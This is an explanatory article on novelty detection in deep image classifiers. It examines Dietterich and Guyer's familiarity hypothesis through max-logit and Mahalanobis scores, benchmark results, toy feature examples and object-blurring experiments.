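# The familiarity hypothesis: do deep novelty detectors notice what is new or only miss what is known?

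## What does a deep novelty detector measure?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the categories in a machine learning system's training data. In computer vision, researchers usually start with an image classifier, a deep neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic units) that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. They compute a single number from the network's internal values and use it to guess whether a picture falls outside those classes. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which is that this number depends mainly on the absence of familiar patterns and hardly at all on the presence of new ones.

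The task exists because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. Its last step converts scores into probabilities that sum to one over the listed classes, so some class always has the highest probability. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives the example of a network that had no suitable class for pictures of rocks and labelled them as baseballs. The highest probability is often large even when no class fits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, and its top class received an average probability of 91%.

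*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (Dietterich, 2021), a lecture given the year before the hypothesis, describes a classifier that Dietterich's group had built for freshwater insects, whose numbers indicate the health of a stream. It covered 54 classes and was right about 90% of the time. But the United States has some 1,200 species of such insects, and field samples also contain small rocks, leaves and trash. A detector can accept a new input as known (a missed novelty) or flag a known input as new (a false novelty). In 2011 the group estimated that, with the threshold set to make both errors equally common, each occurred about 20% of the time. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone dealt with this problem.

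### Novel classes and changed conditions

A known class is a category that appears in the training data, and a novel class is one that does not. *OpenOOD* (2022), a suite of benchmarks, defines open-set recognition as classifying inputs from known classes correctly while detecting inputs from novel ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader. It covers any input drawn from a different distribution than the training data, including known classes under changed conditions, such as typed digits given to a network trained on handwritten ones. In the field's terms, used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a covariate shift changes the input but preserves its label, while a semantic shift introduces a class for which the network has no correct label, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane.

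The difference affects how much we can conclude from a test result. In a common OOD test, researchers train a network on handwritten digits and then mix in pictures of clothing. In a novel-class test, they train it on the digits 1 to 5 and then show it all ten. Dietterich considers the clothing test easier because the two image collections differ in their overall statistics. He also considers it less realistic, since a postal-code reader is unlikely to be given a picture of a shirt. A detector can do well on an OOD test like this by picking up differences in lighting, framing or texture that have little to do with the object.

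Novel inputs also vary in how close they are to the known classes. An airplane is far from the classes of a cat-and-dog classifier, while a fox would be close. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built tests graded by this closeness. For birds, they counted shared attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they counted the steps between two categories in its tree of concepts.

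### Outliers among irises

Before deep learning, researchers mostly treated examples of a novel class as outliers. This seemed natural for data like those in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (Fisher, 1936), which lists the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. Suppose a classifier has been trained only on *versicolor* and *virginica*. Their shortest petal is 3.0 cm long, while the longest *setosa* petal is 1.9 cm. Every *setosa* is therefore far from the training data, and almost any rule based on distance will flag it as novel.

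Now suppose *virginica* is the novel species, as a small example of the near case. Of its 50 flowers, 34 have petals longer than any in the other two species, but 16 fall within the range of *versicolor*. A detector using only petal length would miss those 16, about a third of the total, though the other three measurements would help it catch some of them.

Statisticians have many ways to turn the idea into a score. They can measure the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or estimate the probability density $P(x)$ of the training data and use $-\log P(x)$ as the degree of surprise. Dietterich explains in the lecture that such methods looked like the principled choice because a classifier models only $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, and so assumes that one of the labels applies. Judging whether such inputs occur at all requires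 $P(x)$ or the density within each class, and a classifier doesn't have to estimate either.

Outliers are hard to detect from raw pixels. The amount of data needed for density estimation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and two pictures of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel. Dietterich advised finding a representation in which similar contents lie close together and looking for outliers there. Training a network to classify images produces such a representation as a by-product. But whereas the four measurements in Fisher's iris table describe all three species, the network learns its features from the known classes alone.

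### From image to score

A deep classifier processes an image $x$ in stages. The bulk of the network, called the encoder $E$, converts the image into a list of numbers

$$z = E(x).$$

Each entry $z_j$ is a feature: one number in the network's last hidden layer, high when some learned pattern is found in the image. One network in Dietterich's lecture has 384 of them. For every known class $k$ the network also holds a list of weights $w_k$, and the weighted sum of the features is the logit, or score, of that class:

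$$\ell_k = w_k^\top z = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j.$$

(Many networks add a constant for each class.) A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{i} \exp(\ell_i)}.$$

Novelty scores tap this process at different points. The oldest of the standard ones, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the max softmax, the probability of the winning class:

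$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k \, p(y = k \mid x).$$

The max logit stops one step earlier:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k \, \ell_k.$$

Detectors treat a low max logit or a low max softmax probability as a sign of novelty. The two scores can disagree sharply because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In a network with three classes, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a max softmax probability above 0.999. Logits of 5, −3 and −4 give the same probability, although the max logit is half as large. Logits of 10, 10 and 1 give a max softmax probability of only about 0.5, although the max logit is still 10.

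That last pattern is common when a network has many similar classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that an ordinary picture can then receive a low top probability just because its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed using the max logit instead.

The Mahalanobis score brings the outlier idea into feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each known class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how features vary around those averages:

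$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} (z_i - \mu_k)(z_i - \mu_k)^\top.$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$ and $N$ the total. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by that variation:

$$D(x) = \min_k \, (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k).$$

A high value indicates novelty, although Lee and colleagues reverse the sign so that a high value means familiarity. The scaling gives little weight to deviations in directions where training images already vary a lot. Lee and colleagues preferred features to softmax outputs because a classifier can assign high probability to an abnormal input just because it lies far from any boundary between classes.

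OpenMax, an earlier method, also relied on distance, but measured it between vectors of class scores, or logits. Bendale and Boult averaged these vectors over the correctly classified training images of each class. They reasoned that related classes respond together, so a picture of a hammerhead should also raise the scores of other sharks. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances from each average. For a new image, OpenMax uses this fit to lower the top few logits according to how far the image lies from the corresponding averages, and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. On a mix of 80,000 images from known classes, images from unseen classes and artificial pictures made to fool networks, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than the best threshold on softmax probabilities. Bendale and Boult also kept a probability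 threshold, because some novel images produced a weaker version of the usual pattern of scores.

### How researchers grade a detector

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions, and moving that threshold trades missed novelties against known inputs wrongly flagged as novel. The usual summary measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping which group is called positive and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

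The other common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), does depend on that choice. Lee and colleagues count known inputs as positive. Their threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and the false-positive rate is the share of novel inputs it also accepts. Dietterich counts novel inputs as positive. His threshold flags 95% of novel inputs, and the false-positive rate is the share of known inputs flagged by mistake. He considers this version the most relevant to safety because it fixes the share of novel inputs that can be missed.

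The same detector can look good on one measure and poor on the other. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it with pictures of house numbers. Max softmax reached an AUROC of 0.899, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the known photographs, it also accepted about 68% of the house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis score cut that to about 45%, and to under 4% when they combined several layers of the network and slightly altered each input before scoring it. Results like these made distance in feature space look like the better approach, although house numbers are a far case and come from a different image collection.

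### A plain classifier catches up

By 2021 the leading open-set methods were elaborate. OpenHybrid, which followed most directly from the outlier idea, trained a density estimator on the features alongside the classifier. ARPL+CS learned, for each class, a point in feature space that represented everything outside the class, and it generated artificial "confusing" examples to train against. Vaze and colleagues asked how much of these methods' advantage came simply from better training. They trained an ordinary classifier with the field's usual small network, but for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images and slightly softened labels. They then scored novelty by the max logit.

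The table gives the AUROC on the six standard benchmarks, each averaged over five ways of dividing classes into known and novel.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax, as earlier papers reported it | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
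| ARPL+CS with the improved training | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |
| Max logit with the improved training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

The max logit beat the published results of the other methods on four of the six benchmarks. ARPL+CS also improved when it received the same training, and the average gap between the two methods shrank to 0.03 percentage points. The comparison with OpenHybrid is less controlled because Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published results with their shorter training, so they used those published results instead.

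Most of the improvement came from the classifier, not the choice of score. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones, better training alone raised the AUROC of max softmax from 0.577 to 0.827, and switching to the max logit added only 0.003. On CIFAR10 the switch made more difference, raising AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936. Vaze and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC on novel ones. That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty, which by itself raises the correlation. Across a range of network designs trained only on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for near novel classes and 0.63 for far ones.

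The max logit did not solve the problem either. On the graded tests, its AUROC fell from 0.883 for the easier novel birds to 0.793 for the harder ones, and from 0.787 to 0.728 on ImageNet. The simpler variant of ARPL did worse on birds and slightly better on ImageNet. But the max logit has remained a strong baseline. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that the max logit and the closely related energy score tended to do best across both kinds of benchmark. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) still used the max logit as its baseline, and lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% relative to it by adding information from further logits.

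This result was puzzling because OpenHybrid estimates how probable an input's features are, and the max logit does not. The max logit is a weighted sum of features that a network learned for telling known classes apart, and its formula has no term for novel classes. Dietterich and Guyer had seen the same strong performance in their own experiments, which led them to ask what the max logit was measuring.

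## What does the familiarity hypothesis claim?

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that deep novelty detectors succeed by "detecting the absence of familiar learned features rather than the presence of novelty". A network learns patterns that separate the known classes. A picture of a known object contains many of these patterns, while a picture of a novel object usually contains few, so its logits are low. The low score reflects the missing patterns, so two very different new objects can receive the same score if they lack the same patterns.

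The claim covers more than the max logit. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the term "familiarity score" for both the max logit and the max softmax. In Dietterich and Guyer's view, some more elaborate methods also measure familiarity. ODIN alters each image slightly to raise its top softmax probability before scoring it. Generalized ODIN replaces the logit with a ratio of two learned functions of the same features. ARPL+CS pushes the features of known classes away from the centre of feature space, where novel inputs tend to land.

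### Four types of feature

A refined version of the hypothesis specifies which features should be responsible for the low score. Feature $j$ contributes $w_{kj} z_j$ to the logit of class $k$. If $\bar z_{kj}$ is the average value of that feature over pictures of class $k$, the logit of a new picture differs from the typical one by

$$\Delta \ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,(z_j - \bar z_{kj}).$$

Dietterich and Guyer classify the terms of this sum by the sign of the weight, positive or negative, and by how the feature responds to the object. A presence feature is more active when an object of the class is visible, and an absence feature is more active when none is. Suppose a novel object replaces the familiar one, so that presence features weaken and absence features strengthen. The sign of each weight then determines whether the change in its feature raises or lowers the logit.

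| Feature type | Weight | More active when the familiar object is | Effect of the swap on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | positive | visible | lowers it |
| Negative absence | negative | not visible | lowers it |
| Negative presence | negative | visible | raises it |
| Positive absence | positive | not visible | raises it |

So the max logit can drop for two reasons. Positive presence features lower it by adding less to it than usual. Negative absence features lower it by responding to whatever is there instead, which is closer to detecting something new. The refined hypothesis attributes most of the drop to positive presence features. Dietterich and Guyer list this claim, which is based on a feature-by-feature breakdown of a network's scores, among the highlights of the version published in *Pattern Recognition*.

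The sign of a weight is meaningful only relative to the weights for the other classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine where zero lies. Dietterich and Guyer started training from weights near zero and used weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As a result, each feature's weights summed to almost exactly zero across the classes. In such a network, a negative weight means the feature lowers that class's logit relative to the others.

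### A dog, a cat and a potted plant

A toy classifier illustrates the consequences. It has two classes, dog and car, and four features: fur, snout, wheel and windscreen. The dog weights are (2, 2, −1, −1) and the car weights are (−1, −1, 2, 2). The detector flags a picture as novel if its max logit is below 5.

| Picture | Features | Dog logit | Car logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 12 | −6 | accepted, correctly |
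| Potted plant | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.1 | flagged, correctly |
| Cat | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 10 | −5 | accepted: a missed novelty |
| Half-hidden dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | −1 | flagged: a false novelty |
| Dog beside a plant | (3, 3, 0, 0.3) | 11.7 | −5.4 | accepted, and the plant goes undetected |

The plant has slightly fuzzy leaves and a shiny pot, so it weakly activates the fur and windscreen features. Its dog logit is 11.3 lower than the dog's. Lower activation of fur accounts for 5 of that difference, and lower activation of snout for 6. Both are positive presence features for the dog class. The windscreen feature, here a negative absence feature, accounts for the remaining 0.3. If the hypothesis is right, a breakdown of real networks' scores should look roughly like this one.

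The detector correctly flags the plant because it lacks familiar features, but the same rule causes errors on other images. The detector accepts a cat because it has almost all the features the dog class requires. It flags a half-hidden dog because some of the familiar features are missing. In the last row, it accepts the plant it flagged earlier when a dog stands next to it. Dietterich and Guyer expected errors when objects are partly hidden and when a picture contains both familiar and novel objects.

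### Two rival views

Dietterich and Guyer expect a novel object to lie near the centre of feature space, where few features are active. The older account treats it as an outlier, like a short-petalled *setosa* among Fisher's other irises. If deep features worked like petal length, a novel object would lie in a region of its own, beyond the range of the known classes.

The Mahalanobis score scales the features in the same way for every class, whereas the max logit weights them separately for each class, according to how useful they are for recognising it. Dietterich and Guyer therefore predicted that the max logit would detect novel classes better, although distance might be useful in either case because the centre is also some way from the class averages.

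A poor result for the Mahalanobis score would not be enough to refute the outlier view, because novel inputs may well be outliers in a direction that nobody can choose in advance. Li and colleagues found that only a few directions in feature space help detect any given set of novel images, and that the others mostly add noise. When they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the best directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the novel images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set worked poorly on others.

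The other rival view is that detectors measure uncertainty, because a classifier should be less confident when none of its classes is right. Uncertainty and unfamiliarity often occur together, but not always. An ordinary picture that fits several similar classes has a low top probability, although it is full of familiar features. Conversely, the half-hidden dog in the table has a softmax probability of about 95% for "dog", because nothing in the picture suggests a car, but its max logit is low enough to be a sign of novelty.

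Li and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty over which known label is correct and uncertainty over whether the input belongs to any known class. They used ImageNet photographs that contain several known objects and so have more than one correct label. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Some researchers prefer to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the network's own parameters caused by limited training data. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this doubt shrinks as the training set grows, while the number of things outside the known classes stays the same. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation to the uncertainty in its last layer. Novelty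 detection got worse as they added training data.

Dietterich and Guyer accept that one can interpret the max logit as a measure of uncertainty. But if every network in an ensemble has learned much the same features, they expect a better estimate of how much the networks disagree to help only modestly. They suggest instead building ensembles whose members represent images differently.

### Is the claim a tautology?

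A sceptic could say that the hypothesis was bound to be true, because a score built only from features of known classes could hardly depend on anything else. Dietterich and Guyer come close to conceding this when they write that "in retrospect, it is not surprising" and that familiarity-based detection is apparently an "inherent consequence" of learning from data without the novel classes.

Part of the claim follows from the formula. Two inputs with identical features must receive identical scores, however different they look. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* that when the features of known and unknown classes overlap, no later scoring step can separate them. A feature with zero weight for every class also has no effect on the max logit. If the toy network had a fifth feature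 that responded strongly to leaves but had zero weight for both dog and car, the plant's score would still be 0.7.

The near-zero sums that Dietterich and Guyer found add another constraint. Leaving aside any constants added to the logits, the average logit over $K$ classes is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell_k = \sum_j z_j \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_{kj}\right) \approx 0.$$

A feature that lowers one class's logit must therefore raise another's, so no feature can signal novelty by lowering every logit. The max logit is lowest when the features give every class the same logit.

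But a low score can arise in two ways, and the formula doesn't determine which. The features may all be weak, as with the plant, or they may be strong and cancel out. A dog sitting in a car has features (3, 3, 3, 3). It scores 6 for each class, half the score of the dog alone, although twice as many features are active. If we subtract 0.5 from every weight so that each feature's weights sum to zero, both logits become 0. Novel objects could get low scores in this way, by activating a mix of features from different classes. The hypothesis is that they mostly don't, which can only be tested by measurement.

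Nor does the design of a network guarantee a weak response to unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result that points the other way. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where

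$$\ell(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a.$$

Here $V$ and $a$ are fixed for the region. As long as no two classes have identical rows in $V$, the gaps between the logits grow without limit for almost every starting point, and the top softmax probability approaches 1. The network therefore becomes more confident as an input moves farther from the training data in these directions. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Still, it shows that inputs far from the training data do not automatically produce weak responses.

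With actual images, researchers have often found weak responses. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that signals in the later layers shrank as the researchers rotated pictures or added noise, though the pictures still showed known classes. The evidence on feature norms is mixed. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that one leading detector, PostMax, relies on novel inputs having larger feature norms than known ones, but other researchers have found smaller norms for novel inputs. This disagreement bears on the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is not a tautology.

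### What would count against it

The claim can be read in two ways, which explains some of the apparent conflict. On the narrow reading, the max logit score falls for novel inputs mainly because positive presence features are weak. On the broad reading, training on known classes leaves the network with no features that could reveal a new object, so every score computed from its features has the same limit. Dietterich and Guyer lean towards the broad reading when they compare deep networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. The kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines, and were afterwards almost blind to lines in the other direction.

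The broad reading is easier to challenge. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) trained a second classifier, an oracle, to separate known from novel classes using the first network's features. The oracle learned from labelled examples of the novel classes, which a real detector would not have. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four novel ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.905, against 0.776 for the max logit. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel classes, the better of two oracles reached 0.803, against 0.717. The features therefore contained information about novelty that the max logit did not use. That information could still have been a distinctive pattern of missing features, so the result does not show that any feature responded to something new.

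Rabinowitz and colleagues propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain the unused information. It holds that small classifier weights discard feature responses that could reveal a novel input. For one ImageNet class, they compared known images with the novel images that their network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the novel ones, although the feature vectors looked clearly different. This is a real example of what happened with the leaf feature in the toy network. It counts against the broad reading but fits the narrow one well, since the max logit did not reflect whatever was unusual about those images.

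The contrast between missing familiarity and present novelty would be empty if nobody could describe a detector of the latter kind. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, do describe one. They define novel features as the content of an input that the encoder does not represent meaningfully. To estimate how much there is, they use a special type of network whose whole computation on an image $x$ reduces to a single linear map $\theta(x)$, and compute

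$$G(x) = 1 - \cos\big(\theta(x),\, x\big).$$

The score is high when the map matches the image poorly, which they treat as a sign that the network has left much of the image unexplained. With such a detector, the plant's leaves could themselves raise the novelty score.

The narrow reading predicts missed novelties like the cat, so they are not evidence against it. The hypothesis would be wrong if novel objects that the max logit flags correctly had familiar features about as strong as those of known objects, and negative weights caused most of the drop. Editing the pictures gives another test. Blurring a novel object should leave the max logit low, because the object supplied few familiar features. If the blur raised the score to the level of a picture of a known object, the novel object must have been lowering it. Adding a plant to a picture of a dog should barely change the score, as in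 the toy example, where it fell from 12 to 11.7. A drop to 4 with the dog still in full view would be hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

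## What happens inside a network when it sees a novel object?

A low max logit can come from weak features or from strong features that cancel out. The feature norm, which is the length of the feature vector, helps to tell the two cases apart:

$$\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}.$$

In the toy classifier, the dog has a norm of about 4.2 and the potted plant about 0.6. The dog sitting in a car has a norm of 6, although its max logit is half that of the dog alone. If novel objects mostly got low scores through cancellation, their norms should be about as large as those of known objects. Several groups had found that novel objects have smaller norms than known ones before Dietterich and Guyer proposed their hypothesis.

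### Smaller norms

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (Shalev, Adi and Keshet, 2018) provides an early example. Its networks predicted word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a label such as "truck", instead of class scores. The training objective depended only on the direction of the predicted vector, not its length, but the vectors for unfamiliar inputs still tended to be shorter. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 2.4% of house-number pictures at the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary classifier using max softmax.

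Vaze and colleagues looked at a network's features rather than its outputs. They trained the field's usual small network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average feature norm on test images from all ten. Known and novel images started with similar norms, but the norms of known images grew much more during training. By the end, the norm alone worked well as a novelty score. They also trained a version with only two features to plot every image directly in feature space. The known classes spread out from the origin in different directions, while the novel images stayed closer to it.

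The effect does not depend on class labels. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) used contrastive learning in *CSI*, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. After training on CIFAR-10, the network produced larger norms for CIFAR-10 images than for CIFAR-100 images. In another test, they used an extended version of the method to train on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as novel. The norm alone reached an average AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.901 for similarity to the nearest training image.

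Not every network follows this pattern. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports models in which novel inputs do not have smaller norms, and *ReAct* (2021) describes novel inputs that trigger abnormal activations.

### The centre of feature space

Dietterich and Guyer also relied on evidence about where novel inputs lie. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather around a single point $F^*$. They estimated this point by feeding the network images of pure random noise and averaging the resulting features. The distance from it then served as a score:

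$$\text{FSSD}(x) = \lVert E(x) - F^* \rVert.$$

A small distance indicates novelty, so this score works in the opposite direction from the Mahalanobis score.

Huang and colleagues trained a network on celebrity faces and then gave it ImageNet photographs. The images closest to $F^*$ contained no face, or only something resembling one. Low-quality faces lay farther away and high-quality faces farther still, as we would expect if distance from $F^*$ measures familiarity. They saw similar concentration in several types of network, and their detector also worked on DNA sequences from bacteria. They limit their claim to inputs of bounded size, so it does not conflict with the theorem by Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs that grow without limit.

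The word "centre" means slightly different things in these studies. Vaze and colleagues mean the origin, where every feature is zero, while Huang and colleagues mean the place where noise images end up, which need not be the origin. Elsewhere it is the middle of a two-dimensional map of the network's features. Dietterich and Guyer drew such a map for a DenseNet, a common type of image network, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. The known classes formed six clusters around the edge, and the novel images mostly filled the middle. Tack and colleagues drew a similar map but warn that the technique does not show the true shape of feature space. Such methods compress hundreds of dimensions into two and can distort distances, so the maps are weaker evidence than the norms.

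### Counting active features

A small norm could mean that all the features are slightly weaker or that a few strong ones are missing. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer counted how many features exceeded a threshold in their CIFAR-10 network. With the threshold at 1, images of known classes activated about 10 features on average and images of novel classes about 6. Novel images had fewer active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

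They found the same order on CIFAR-100, with ten known and ten novel classes. Here they also took the images that the network assigned to a given class and counted the logit contributions with absolute values above a threshold. Novel images had fewer large contributions for each of the ten known classes.

If cancellation explained the low scores of most novel images, as with the dog in a car, those images would have at least as many large contributions as known images. In the second count they had fewer, so at least in this network, their low scores came mainly from weak responses.

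We can't tell from the counts what the missing features normally respond to. Few of them respond to only one class. In the CIFAR-100 network, Dietterich and Guyer called a feature active if it exceeded the 60th percentile of all activations on known images. Most of the 384 features were active on 30% to 50% of the known test images, and none was active on fewer than 20%. A feature that responded to only one of the ten classes would have been active on about 10%. The features could also represent the background. A detector might flag a boat only because its training images contained no water, and the boat images would still have smaller norms.

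### Blurring the object

To test whether the missing features describe the object, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked the exact outline of each object. They discarded pictures with several objects, as well as the "person" and "chair" classes, which often appear alongside other things. That left only 3,794 pictures, so they added about 295,000 from matching ImageNet classes, merging narrower classes such as dog breeds into "dog". They dropped three more classes that had no match in ImageNet.

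Eight of the remaining 15 classes, chosen at random, served as the known classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train. The other seven were novel: bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and TV monitor. Several novel classes resemble a known one. For example, cats have fur and faces like dogs, and motorbikes have two wheels like bicycles.

They then made a second copy of each known picture in which they blurred the object and left the background alone. The blur was strong. It replaced each pixel of the object with a nearly even average over a square 31 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. If $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on picture $i$, and $\tilde z_{ij}$ is its value on the blurred copy, the blurring effect is

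$$BE(i,j) = z_{ij} - \tilde z_{ij}.$$

Suppose a fur feature falls from 3 to 0.5 when the dog is blurred. Its blurring effect is 2.5, and the positive value means it is acting as a presence feature. A negative value indicates an absence feature, which a network can build by subtracting the response to some pattern from a large constant. A value near zero means the blur made no net difference, perhaps because the feature responds only to the background.

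One picture may be unusual, so Dietterich and Guyer averaged the effect over the $N_k$ pictures of each known class $k$. They called the result the on-object score:

$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \left(z_{ij} - \tilde z_{ij}\right).$$

They counted feature $j$ as a presence feature for class $k$ if this score was above 0.02, as an absence feature if it was below −0.02, and as neutral otherwise. A feature can therefore be a presence feature for dogs and neutral for trains. Combining this category with the sign of the feature's weight gives the four types in the refined hypothesis.

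Blurring is an imperfect way to remove an object. It leaves the outline in place, so a feature that responds to the shape of a dog may hardly change and be classed as neutral. Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge that a large blurring effect is enough to show that a feature depends on the object, but a small effect does not rule this out. Blurring could also raise a feature's activity by adding something new to the image. A smooth patch in the shape of a dog is unusual in a photograph, and a feature that becomes more active may be responding to the patch rather than to the missing dog.

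### Where the logit goes

With the features sorted, Dietterich and Guyer could work out which types lowered the score of a novel picture. For each feature, they subtracted its contribution to the logit on the new picture, $c_{ijk} = w_{kj}\, z_{ij}$, from its average contribution over pictures of class $k$, written $\bar c_{jk}$. The shortfall is

$$\delta_{ijk} = \bar c_{jk} - c_{ijk}.$$

A positive value means the feature lowers the logit compared with a typical member of the class. The table shows the total of these values for each of the four types in image 838. This image has the lowest max logit of the novel pictures, so the detector ranked it as the most novel of them.

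| Feature type | Reduction in the logit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | 6.232 | 83% |
| Negative absence | 1.114 | 15% |
| Negative presence | 0.130 | 2% |
| Positive absence | 0.050 | 1% |

Most of the drop came from positive presence features, which normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class. In the toy example, these features accounted for 11 of the 11.3 points the potted plant lost. Negative absence features contributed somewhat more in the real network. Dietterich and Guyer counted both types as support for the hypothesis, because a known object should activate positive presence features and suppress negative absence features. Under the stricter version of the hypothesis, which singles out positive presence features, the 15% is a modest exception.

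The total for negative absence features is also the net of two opposing effects. Many of these features, which usually respond when the familiar object is missing, became more active on image 838. But many others became less active, which raised the logit. We would expect some absence features to weaken too if the image produced a weak response overall.

The four totals leave out neutral features, which may be a gap. In the toy classifier, the windscreen feature has a negative weight for "dog". It does not respond to pictures of dogs, blurred or not, so the blurring test would class it as neutral. Yet it was the only feature that lowered the plant's score by responding to something in the picture. A rival account would depend on real features of this kind. Dietterich and Guyer report that setting the threshold to 0 instead of 0.02 did not change their conclusions. This largely answers the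 objection, because hardly any real feature will have an average blurring effect of exactly zero.

### All 857 novel pictures

Image 838 is an extreme case, but Dietterich and Guyer also repeated the breakdown for all 857 novel pictures and arranged them from lowest to highest max logit. Positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Negative absence and positive absence features showed similar but very weak trends, and negative presence features contributed almost nothing.

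Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The shortfalls add up to the gap between the typical logit and the picture's own logit, so their total must shrink, more or less, as the max logit rises. But the arithmetic does not determine which type of feature is responsible. Negative features could have produced most of the variation if some novel objects had activated them strongly and others had not.

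The positive presence effect changed sign for novel pictures at the high end of the ranking, which activated the familiar features more strongly than an average picture of the class did. A cat with a very dog-like face could do this if many of the dog pictures were taken from behind or far away. A detector based on the max logit would classify such a picture as known. The same type of feature therefore accounts for both the novel objects the detector caught and the ones it missed.

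The detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.671 on unblurred pictures (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). Given a random pair of one known and one novel picture, it ranked the known one as more novel about a third of the time. The similarity between classes such as cat and dog may explain part of this. The breakdown describes a network that often failed at the task, and a better detector might get its advantage from a different mix of features.

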